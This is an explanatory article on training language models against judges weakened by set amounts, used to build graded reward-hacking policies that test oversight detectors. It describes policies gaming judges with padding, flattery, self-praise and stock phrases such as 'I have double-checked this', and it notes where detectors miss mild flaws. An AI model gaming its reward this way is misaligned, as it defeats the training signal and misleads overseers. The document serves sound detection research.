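# Training against judges weakened by degrees to measure how sensitive oversight detectors are

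## What is a graded judge, and why test a detector with one?

Developers shape much of a large language model's final behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a judge scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The judge may be a program that compares answers with a key, a second language model, or a person. Judges make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores can learn those mistakes along with the task.

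A graded judge is a judge that a researcher has deliberately weakened by a measured amount. The researcher trains a copy of the same model against each setting of the judge, from no added weakness to a large one. If all goes well, this produces a family of models whose flaws have a known cause and grow in steps. Researchers can then use these models to test detectors, the methods developers use to find out whether a model has gone wrong. A fair test needs models known to have a flaw, models known to lack it, and many in between, but ordinary models don't come with those labels.

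### How a judge shapes a policy

The model in training is the policy. Most experiments with weakened judges train it by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. One round has four steps, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay it out. The policy writes several answers to the same question. The judge gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. A formula turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer stands above or below its own group. An update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For answer i in a group of G answers, the advantage is

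Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. An older method, PPO, needed a second large model to estimate how well the policy would do on average. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

If a question has four answers, one good and three bad, a faultless judge gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one gets −0.58. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the bad answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then pushes the policy towards that bad answer as strongly as towards the good one, whose advantage has fallen by about 40%.

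The problem is worse on questions that the policy cannot yet answer correctly. If all four answers are bad, a faultless judge scores them all zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If a faulty judge accepts one of them, that bad answer gets the full +1.73. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, notes the general rule that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes.

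Reward hacking is when a policy gains reward through the judge's errors instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates it from specification gaming, a broader term for meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point. In reward hacking, the policy exploits the scoring mechanism itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists padding, flattery and made-up reasoning among the common forms in text models. A more absurd form is answering a mathematics problem with a lone "{", which certain language-model judges will mark as correct.

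*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking formally. It writes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. Reward hacking is under way when the expected bias term rises during training while expected true quality stays level or falls. The judge's score alone cannot reveal this, because an increase in either bias or true quality raises the score, so true quality has to be measured separately.

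### From dose to severity to detection

An experiment with a graded judge therefore has three quantities, each affecting the next. The dose is how large a weakness the researcher builds into the judge. The severity is how strong the flaw in the trained policy turns out to be. The response is whether the detector flags the policy or one of its outputs.

Measuring severity requires gold labels, the true verdicts on the answers, which the policy never sees and which don't affect its reward. To get them, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used mathematics problems. A simple program compared the policy's final answer with the reference answer, while a faulty language-model judge gave the rewards. The program agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers, and the five exceptions were correct answers that the policy had failed to put in the required box. Severity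 was the share of the policy's outputs that were wrong by the gold label, were accepted by the judge, and belonged to a known family of tricks. The onset of reward hacking is the training step at which severity first passes a fixed level, which Lyu and colleagues set at five percentage points above the start, on two checks in a row.

The detector's results are plotted against severity rather than directly against the dose because a weakness in the judge has no effect until the policy encounters it. A judge may accept "{" every time, but a policy that never writes a lone "{" gains no reward from that. If a detector then passes the policy as sound, the detector is right, and the experimenter would be wrong to count the case as a miss. The experimenter must also measure severity without using the detector under test, since otherwise the detector's results would be compared partly with its own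 output.

The other requirement is a control. The researcher trains the same starting model on the same questions against a clean judge, meaning the same judge without the planted weakness. Yan and Hewitt (2026) used such pairs in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In their coding task, the true reward went to programs that passed all ten tests, and the faulty reward went only to programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one. A policy trained on the true reward still writes some half-working programs, which fit the definition of a hack. For one of their models, 15% of the control's answers were hacks, compared with 67% for the model trained on the faulty reward. Training on the faulty reward accounts for the 52-point difference, or a little over three quarters of the second model's hacks, and a detector should not be penalized for missing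 the rest.

Some experiments blur the difference between a clean judge and a perfect one. Wang and colleagues use an ordinary language model, with whatever biases it already has, as their clean judge, and they also use its score as their reference for true quality. They acknowledge that "unbiased" in their notation means only that nobody has added the target bias. There may be no better reference for essays and medical advice, but a severity measured this way reflects the clean judge's mistakes.

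Researchers can also produce graded flaws without a judge. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, mixed written examples of reward hacking into the training text of three models, at shares of 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 and 100%. This takes fewer resources and is easier to control than training against a weak judge, but the model only copies hacks that somebody else wrote. A policy trained against a weak judge has to find the hack by trial and error, as it would in a real training run, and a detector may respond differently to a flaw learned that way.

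### Two sets of errors

The judge makes errors and so does the detector, and the literature uses the same words for both. In the work of Lyu and colleagues, the "false-positive rate" is the share of problems on which a judge accepts a worthless answer. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of anomaly detectors for simulated robots, it is how often a detector raises the alarm when practically nothing has changed. These are close to opposites. A judge's "positive" is a good answer and a detector's "positive" is a flawed model, so a judge's false positive lets something bad through, while a detector's false positive accuses something sound. Separate names avoid the muddle:

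| | Judge | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The policy's answers in training | Outputs, policies or training runs |
| Something bad gets through | Wrongful acceptance rate: share of bad answers that it rewards | Miss rate: share of flawed cases that it fails to flag |
| Something sound gets blamed | Wrongful rejection rate: share of good answers that it refuses to reward | False-alarm rate: share of clean cases that it flags |

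The researcher chooses which errors the judge makes, then runs the experiment to find out which errors the detector makes.

### The three dials

A researcher can weaken a judge in at least three ways, and each has its own measure of dose.

The simplest is noise. The researcher takes a correct verdict and flips it with a fixed probability. This dial has two numbers, because the two kinds of flip can differ:

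p = Pr(reward = 1 | bad answer) and q = Pr(reward = 0 | good answer)

Here p is the wrongful acceptance rate and q the wrongful rejection rate. Rad and colleagues combine them into J = 1 − p − q, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for a judge that favours bad answers over good ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define errors as random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is good or bad, and not on the question or the wording. With random errors, p and q therefore stay constant as the policy changes during training. A systematic error depends on the question or the answer, so its rate can change with the policy.

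The next dial is the magnitude of a bias. The judge pays extra for some feature that has nothing to do with quality. Wang and colleagues write it as

biased score = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and α is the dose. Their features included particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout and self-praise. They set α to 0.5 in their main runs and also tried 0.3 and 1.0. One way to read α is as a price: it is the amount of clean score that the policy can give up for the feature and still break even. Suppose one answer has a clean score of 0.6 and lacks the feature, and another has a clean score of 0.4 and has it. At α = 0.1 the better answer still wins, by 0.6 to 0.5. At α = 0.3 the worse one wins, by 0.7 to 0.6. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 leaves no room for a small bonus, but the researcher can vary how often the feature turns a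 refusal into an acceptance.

The last dial is the coverage of a blind spot. A blind spot is a kind of question or answer on which the judge errs consistently, and its coverage is the share of the relevant cases affected:

coverage = (cases in the category with a wrong verdict) / (all relevant cases in the category)

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, set the coverage of a judge's blind spot by hand. Their 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the untrained policy answered correctly. They made the judge reject zero, four, eight or all twelve of those answers, for coverages of 0, 33, 67 and 100%, and left every other verdict unchanged. Even full coverage affects only 1.6% of the training questions, so a researcher who looked only at the judge's overall error rate would barely notice the change.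 These errors are wrongful rejections, but a blind spot can also consist of wrongful acceptances.

A blind spot with coverage of one third makes the same four of the twelve answers fail at every attempt. Noise that strikes the category one third of the time makes each of the twelve fail now and then, so over many attempts they all still earn most of their reward.

### Three judges with one error rate

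The dials matter because a judge's error rate alone doesn't show most of what a model will learn from it. Suppose three judges each accept every good answer and 10 of 100 bad ones, so all three have a wrongful acceptance rate of 10%.

One judge picks its ten at random. A bad answer then earns 0.1 on average and a good answer earns 1, and no change in wording can raise the bad answer's average. The policy still does best by answering well, though its training signal is somewhat noisier than a clean judge would give.

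Another judge accepts any answer that contains the phrase "I have double-checked this", and ten of the hundred bad answers happened to contain it. Its wrongful acceptance rate of 10% depends more on the untrained policy's habits than on the judge. Once the policy puts the phrase in every answer, the unchanged judge accepts all hundred bad answers, and the rate rises to 100%. Every reward in every group is then 1, every advantage is 0, and training no longer improves the policy at the task.

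The third judge accepts any answer about maritime law, the subject of ten of the bad answers. The policy cannot make this error more common by changing its style, since users choose the questions. Training does not correct the policy's answers on maritime law, but the policy keeps improving on other subjects. Suppose the ninety bad answers on other subjects fall to ten and the ten on maritime law remain. The judge still wrongly accepts ten bad answers, but now out of twenty instead of a hundred, so its wrongful acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 50%.

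Real training runs support the general point. Egashira and colleagues planted several kinds of error in a judge of arithmetic and found that the pattern of the errors, more than their overall rate, determined how the policy turned out. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from their survey.

The three policies would also test a detector in different ways. The policy trained against the random judge may have no flaw to find, in which case flagging it would be a false alarm. The policy that learned the phrase uses it in nearly every answer, so a person could spot it in a minute, though a detector might not recognise it as a hack. The policy with the gap in maritime law looks ordinary until it is asked about that subject.

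### What a detector looks at, and why one result is not enough

Detectors differ in what they get to see. Four kinds appear in this research:

- Readers of outputs are people or language models that check finished answers.
- Readers of reasoning check the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer; the one that Yan and Hewitt tested receives the task, the question and the working, and returns a yes or a no.
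- Probes on internal activations are small classifiers that take in the numbers inside the network while it writes; Wilhelm and colleagues fitted theirs on the models with 0% and 100% hacking text and then tried it on the mixtures.
- Agents that read training logs compare early answers with late ones and name the step at which hacking began; the agent of Wang and colleagues sees the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the split between clean score and bonus.

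Detectors also differ in the unit they assess. A probe or a detector that reads reasoning usually assesses one answer, while an agent with a training log assesses a whole run. A detector that misses 20% of flawed answers can still catch every flawed policy if it sees enough answers from each.

Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 severely flawed policies, 10 of 100 mildly flawed ones and 5 of 100 controls. A developer who tests it only on the severe cases would report a miss rate of 5% and call the detector excellent. On the mild cases the miss rate is 90%, hardly better than the 95% expected from flagging policies at random at the false-alarm rate. Pooling the two groups gives a miss rate of 47.5%, which mostly reflects how many policies of each kind the tester included. All three figures are correct, but none shows how severe a flaw must be before the detector starts to work. A developer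 would want to know this because flaws are worth catching early, while they are still mild.

The same problem arises outside language models. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, the share of cases that anomaly detectors caught rose along an S-shaped curve as the disturbance grew. At the same strength of disturbance, the detectors did well on two of the simulated robots but no better than chance on another. Testing only one robot at that strength could therefore have made the detectors look either effective or useless.

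Toxicologists deal with this difficulty by using dose-response curves. They give groups of subjects increasing doses of a substance and plot how many respond, or how strongly. *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the usual curve, in which there is often no response at low doses, then a small fraction of subjects respond, and more respond as the dose rises. One standard result is the highest dose at which the exposed group shows no significant increase in harm over an unexposed control group. According to the EPA, some assessments of short exposures also set separate levels for mild, passing effects and for serious or irreversible ones.

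Experiments with graded judges give two curves of this sort. The first plots the policy's severity against the judge's dose, with policies trained against the clean judge as the unexposed group. The second, the detection curve, plots the probability that the detector flags a policy, at a fixed false-alarm rate, against the dose or, better, the policy's severity.

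## What does random noise in the judge do to the trained policy?

Random noise is the easiest weakness to build into a judge, but it is a poor way to plant a flaw in the trained policy. As long as the judge still favours good answers over bad ones, the policy mostly turns out as a weaker version of the one a clean judge would have produced.

### Why random errors only shrink the signal

Let r* be the gold label of an answer, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and r the noisy judge's reward. With a wrongful acceptance rate of p and a wrongful rejection rate of q, a bad answer earns p on average and a good one 1 − q. Gupta and Joshi put both cases on one line:

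E[r | r*] = p + (1 − p − q) × r* = p + J × r*

The average reward is therefore J times the true reward plus a constant, p. Every answer receives this constant, whether good or bad, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. This leaves the clean signal multiplied by J.

Suppose the judge has p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, so that J = 0.7, and a group contains one good answer and three bad ones. The expected reward is 0.9 for the good answer and 0.2 for each bad one, so the group average is 0.375. Relative to that average, the good answer scores +0.525 and each bad one −0.175. With a perfect judge, these values would be +0.75 and −0.25. The noise shrinks both to 70% of their clean size without changing their signs.

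GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes. Rad and colleagues show that the expected gap in advantage between good and bad answers is J/σ, where σ is that standard deviation. If a policy answers badly three times in four, the noise in the example raises σ from 0.43 to 0.48, so the gap falls to 63% of its clean size instead of the 70% it would be without the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise finds that the scaling by J is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, but that ordinary GRPO needs a further correction. Since σ is never negative, only J can reverse the direction of learning.

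### Learning, drift and collapse

From this gap, Rad and colleagues derived a prediction for a whole training run. Write m for the probability that the policy answers a given question badly. In their simplest model, which has only two kinds of answer and very small training steps, m changes at the rate

dm/dt = −η × (J/σ) × m² × (1 − m)²

where η is the learning rate. Apart from J, nothing on the right can change sign. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts with nothing to steer it, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. The prediction for positive J is "rate, not fate": a judge with J = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but the policy should end up in the same place. Noise or no noise, learning is slow where the policy nearly always fails, and a question that it never answers correctly stays unsolved.

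To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. A test suite supplied the correct verdicts, which they flipped at set rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. They then measured how many of 594 held-out problems the policy solved at the first attempt, using the test suite's unflipped verdicts.

| J | Wrongful acceptance rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Problems solved |
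|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. Training against a judge only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability. The limit on answer length may have contributed to this loss. A deteriorating policy may write longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to any answer cut off at the limit, which adds wrongful rejections and lowers the real J further.

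There is less support for the "not fate" half of the prediction, that noise doesn't change where training ends up. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they ever would. Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues come closer to supporting it. Training without noise raised the share of correct answers from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors of one type at a time, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed this improvement and had little effect on the final share.

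Many training runs also penalize the policy for moving too far from the starting model, and in those runs the end point does depend on J. Training settles where the penalty balances the effect of the judge's reward. Noise weakens that effect, so the policy ends up closer to the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reaches the same conclusion. According to Gupta and Joshi, the losses in its experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, although part of that may come from an unusual training setup, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

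In the two rows with J = 0.3, wrongful acceptances did 1.4 points more damage than wrongful rejections, even though J was equal. The division by σ can explain this difference. When 12.8% of answers are correct, a judge that rejects 70% of good answers and accepts no bad ones gives very few rewards, so σ is only about 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. A judge that accepts 70% of bad answers gives a mixture of rewards and refusals, so σ is about 0.44 and the gap is only 0.68. These figures assume very large groups. For groups of eight, the size used in these runs, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, so the gap is still larger for the judge that wrongly rejects answers.

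Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to the last stage of training, but their own result for that stage implies the opposite. With no wrongful rejections, bad answers should disappear as 1/t², which is faster than the 1/t they derive otherwise. A policy that solves 15% of problems is also far from the last stage.

### Which verdicts flip together

J also doesn't measure whether the judge's errors come singly or in batches. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The policy wrote sixteen answers per problem, and the reward was the share of tests an answer passed. The results for each problem form a grid, with a row for each answer and a column for each test. The researchers flipped 10% of the results in four ways and scored the policies with the correct tests. The table gives the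 best average score each policy reached.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean judge) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all sixteen answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One answer, on all three tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips applied to the whole group alike lowered the policy's performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips applied to single answers, or to single results within them, lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points.

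Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-grid flips for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the loss was 0.5 points at 15%, 0.6 at 20% and 2.0 at 30%, but 8.4 at 40%. The small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

All four kinds of flip have the same J, 0.8, and the same expected reward, so the difference must come from how GRPO handles each group. Flipping the whole grid reverses the sign of every advantage. At a 10% flip rate, nine updates are correct for each one that is reversed, so on average 80% of the signal survives. If all sixteen answers fail every test, flipping the grid gives them all full reward, but every advantage is still zero, so the flip does no harm.

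Single-answer flips affect that last group very differently. The judge has an 81% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of sixteen bad answers, and GRPO's division turns a lone acceptance into an advantage of nearly +4. The resulting updates go in random directions and should cancel out over many steps, but each one still moves the policy. This fits the larger losses, though Plesner and colleagues warn that the algebra alone cannot prove which kind of noise trains the better policy.

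Most of the rows in the table rest on one or two runs, so chance matters, and another of their experiments happens to show how much. They set the two error rates separately and applied each error to a whole group of answers at once. If only one error occurs, all the answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group; if both occur, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged, so any difference between two runs with swapped rates should be due to chance. Such pairs differed by as much as 2.6 points. A loss of 3 to 5 points is therefore probably real, but a gap of 2 points between single runs means very little. Because of the same symmetry, this experiment can't show which type of error does more damage, and the comparison by Rad and colleagues remains the better evidence on that.

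The noise never altered the −0.25 penalty for answers without a proper code block. So even at 50% noise, with J at zero, the policy could still learn to format its answers. Its best score at that noise level averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training.

### Does training tolerate 40% wrong verdicts?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim for robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for some of the questions, flipped the verdict on every answer. With a clean judge, the policy's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 5% to 75.85%. It reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, but training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

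In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that training is not robust to noise. They re-examined an experiment in which Shao and colleagues had used a model's own answers that were marked wrong as the answer key. Of 20 such answers they checked by hand, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check with language models and manual review removed 16.4% of the data.

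Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining data, in which every answer key was wrong, and compared it with the same model trained on correct keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. They found similar damage from ordinary human mistakes. In a sample of 600 database-query tasks, 372 had errors, and models trained on the uncorrected sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected one.

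Lv and colleagues knew the true verdict and reversed it, so none of this shows that their flipped labels included correct ones. Zhu and Kang raise a different objection to their work, that the judges in such training are usually fixed programs, which do not make errors at random.

That objection largely explains why the results differ. A wrong answer key is wrong every time the question comes up. The judge rejects every correct answer, so q = 1 on that question, and it accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. This makes J = 1 − p − 1 = −p, so the training signal is zero or reversed. If 40% of the keys are wrong, the policy gets good feedback on 60% of questions and useless or harmful feedback on the rest. Random flips at 40% give J = 0.2 on every question, a weak signal that still favors correct answers.

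The model was also already inclined to make the mistakes in the wrong keys, so it had less to learn from them and earned 149% more reward on them during training than on the correct keys. These errors are systematic, not random, and Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to reconcile the two papers.

The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. The MATH-500 score fell by a little over 3 points with half the answer keys wrong and by 3.8 points with 40% of verdicts flipped, though one paper calls this robust and the other calls it destructive.

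Whether a 3.8-point loss is large depends on how much the verdicts contributed. Lv and colleagues also trained a policy without checking its answers, rewarding it instead for stock phrases such as "First I need to". It peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. Checking the answers therefore added about 5.6 points, and flipping 40% of the verdicts removed about two thirds of that gain. Most of the climb from 5% needed no correct verdicts, so it is weak evidence of how well training works with wrong ones.

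The effect of noise also depends on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo families. It suggests that Qwen had already seen the test problems, in which case almost any reward may seem to work. Gupta and Joshi cite a check in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

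Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the experiments of Lv and colleagues, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability, since the model did poorly even with a clean judge. The training method may also have contributed. They used PPO, which has no group average to cancel a reward that every answer receives, so if all the answers to a question are bad and their rewards are flipped, PPO can reinforce all of them. Plesner and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Python with GRPO. Its best scores stayed between 0.643 and 0.678 at the noise rates they tried, close to the 0.658 of the clean runs. But even the clean runs fell to 0.505 by the end, so this model seems to be fragile with or without noise.

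### Using noise as a control

These results make random noise a poor way to build a graded set of flaws. A policy trained at J = 0.3 solves fewer problems than one trained at J = 1, but it doesn't learn a particular trick. Random errors don't favour any one trick, unlike consistent errors that the policy can trigger. A detection curve plotted against the noise level would mostly show how the detector responds to bad work.

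That makes noise useful as a control. Suppose a policy trained against a biased judge gets 60% of its answers right, one trained against the clean judge gets 75%, and a detector flags the first. The detector may have detected the trick that policy learned, or it may only be reacting to weaker answers. Testing it on a third policy, trained against a randomly noisy judge, can separate the two explanations. If the detector flags that policy just as often, it is probably responding to low quality.

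Giving the noisy judge and the biased judge the same wrongful acceptance rate may not be enough to match them, because random errors often do less harm than systematic errors at the same rate. The policy trained against the noisy judge could end up at 72% gold-label accuracy. The researcher should also match the policies on gold-label accuracy, by raising the noise or taking an earlier checkpoint. The errors also have to be redrawn each time a question comes up, because errors that repeat on the same questions amount to a blind spot.

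Heavy noise makes a bad control because once J drops below zero, the policy learns to prefer bad answers, which is a flaw in its own right. Results also become erratic as J approaches zero. In the whole-grid runs of Plesner and colleagues, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 1.4 points with a clean judge, 3.1 at 40% noise and 34 at 50%.

Even at moderate noise levels, the researcher should check what else has changed in the policy. Plesner and colleagues found that answer length changed in much the same way over training with 10% noise as without it. But the survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a case in which Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematics with noisy verdicts, some of them tied to the format of the answer. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. A detector that flagged such a policy would have found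 real damage that nobody had planted.

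## What happens as a bias in the judge's scores grows?

A consistent bonus for an irrelevant feature gives the policy a particular trick to learn, which random noise does not. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a training environment based on such bonuses, and used it to study how reward hacking develops and to test detectors.

### A judge in two parts

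CHERRL scores every answer with two copies of the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. One copy, the clean judge, grades the answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The other checks for one planted feature and returns 1 or 0. The policy's reward is the clean score plus a bonus of α times the second copy's result. The software logs the two parts separately, so the researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the bonus at every step.

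The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. Four biases were each tested on both datasets, giving eight settings, all with α = 0.5. The lexical bias rewarded words such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and warm closing phrases, the self-praise bias rewarded remarks on how well the answer met the request, and the format bias rewarded a three-part layout.

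To find when hacking began, Wang and colleagues tracked two measures. The reward gap is the average difference between the biased score and the clean score. Because each answer gets either the full bonus, α, or none, the gap equals α times the share of answers with the feature. At α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five has it. Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring answers (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) in which a fixed text-matching rule finds the feature. This overstates how common the feature is among all answers, because at α = 0.5 an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

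Onset is the first step at which both measures, averaged over five steps, pass their thresholds. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried all twelve combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30%). They took the most common result as the onset and reported the range. They also checked whether people could see the features. Five people gave each of 120 answers one of three labels, without knowing which training step it came from. All five agreed on 85 of the answers.

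| Setting (α = 0.5) | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 9.6 |

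The last column compares each policy with one trained on the clean judge. That clean-judge policy scored 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. No hacking appeared in the two remaining settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The same dose produced anything from no visible flaw to a loss of 11 points. The self-praise policies began hacking last and lost the most, so a flaw that appears early isn't necessarily severe.

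### What makes a policy find the feature early or late

Wang and colleagues explain the onsets by how strongly the feature goes with good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among good answers) / (odds of the feature among bad answers)

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers from the first 60 steps. A good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. If 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (20/80) / (30/70) = 0.58. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers, so training on the task reinforces it even before the bonus has much effect. If the ratio is below 1, the bonus has to counteract the clean score, which tends to favor answers without the feature.

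The table fits this account fairly well. The two self-praise runs have by far the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets. But the lexical run on VerInstruct has the highest ratio and only the third-earliest onset. There are also only six runs, and Gupta and Joshi list the study among those that use a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some such relation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that a behaviour becomes more common if it goes together with high reward among the starting model's own answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, and for light training, their result comes down to

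change in the feature's share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

where p is the feature's share at the start and β is the strength of the training. In CHERRL, the difference in the last bracket is α − d, where d is how far the clean scores of answers with the feature fall below those of the others. If self-praising answers average 0.45 and the rest 0.60, d is 0.15. A bonus of 0.1 would then let self-praise die out, while a bonus of 0.3 would make it spread. So the formula predicts a smallest effective dose, which differs from feature to feature.

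How fast a feature spreads also depends on how common it already is, through the factor p(1 − p). A feature present in 10% of answers initially spreads about 90 times as fast as one present in 0.1%, and a feature that never occurs can't spread at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why no hacking occurred in two of their settings.

Shapira and colleagues used flattery to test the direction of the effect. For 30 to 40% of questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, publicly available reward models on average gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The researchers selected among finished answers and didn't train a policy, so the result supports the direction of the prediction but not its timing.

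The other factor in CHERRL is how hard the feature is to produce, which Wang and colleagues use to explain how fast it spreads after onset. In five of the six hacked runs, the shortcut rate rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format run on VerInstruct. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the lexical one in 100% of 300 attempts, tone in 99%, self-praise in 95% and format in only 66%. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run and one difficult feature.

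### Turning up the bonus

Wang and colleagues then repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0. The last column below shows how long the feature took to spread from 20% to 60% prevalence in the lexical runs, and from 20% to 30% in the format runs, which were much slower.

| Setting | α | Onset | Step at 20% prevalence | Further steps to 60% or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 29 |
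| | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 18 |
| | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 140 |
| | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 140 |
| | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 143 |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both settings. Bonus size had little effect on how fast the flaw then spread, except that the lexical feature took about 50% longer to spread with the smallest bonus.

For the format runs, even the earlier onset may be an artefact of the measurement. The researchers chose the gap thresholds for α = 0.5 and don't mention adjusting them for the other doses. The lowest threshold, 0.08, corresponds to 27% of answers at α = 0.3, 16% at 0.5 and 8% at 1.0. Suppose the feature had spread in the same way in all three runs, reaching 8% of answers at step 262, 16% at step 301 and 27% at step 316. The definition would still have produced the three onsets in the table, even though a larger bonus had not made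 the feature spread faster. The format feature also reached 20% prevalence at nearly the same step in each run, which supports this explanation.

The lexical runs are better evidence because the feature also reached 20% prevalence much earlier in those runs when the bonus was larger. Some of this difference could come from the high-score filter, which lets in more answers with the feature as α rises, but the format runs show no sign of this effect.

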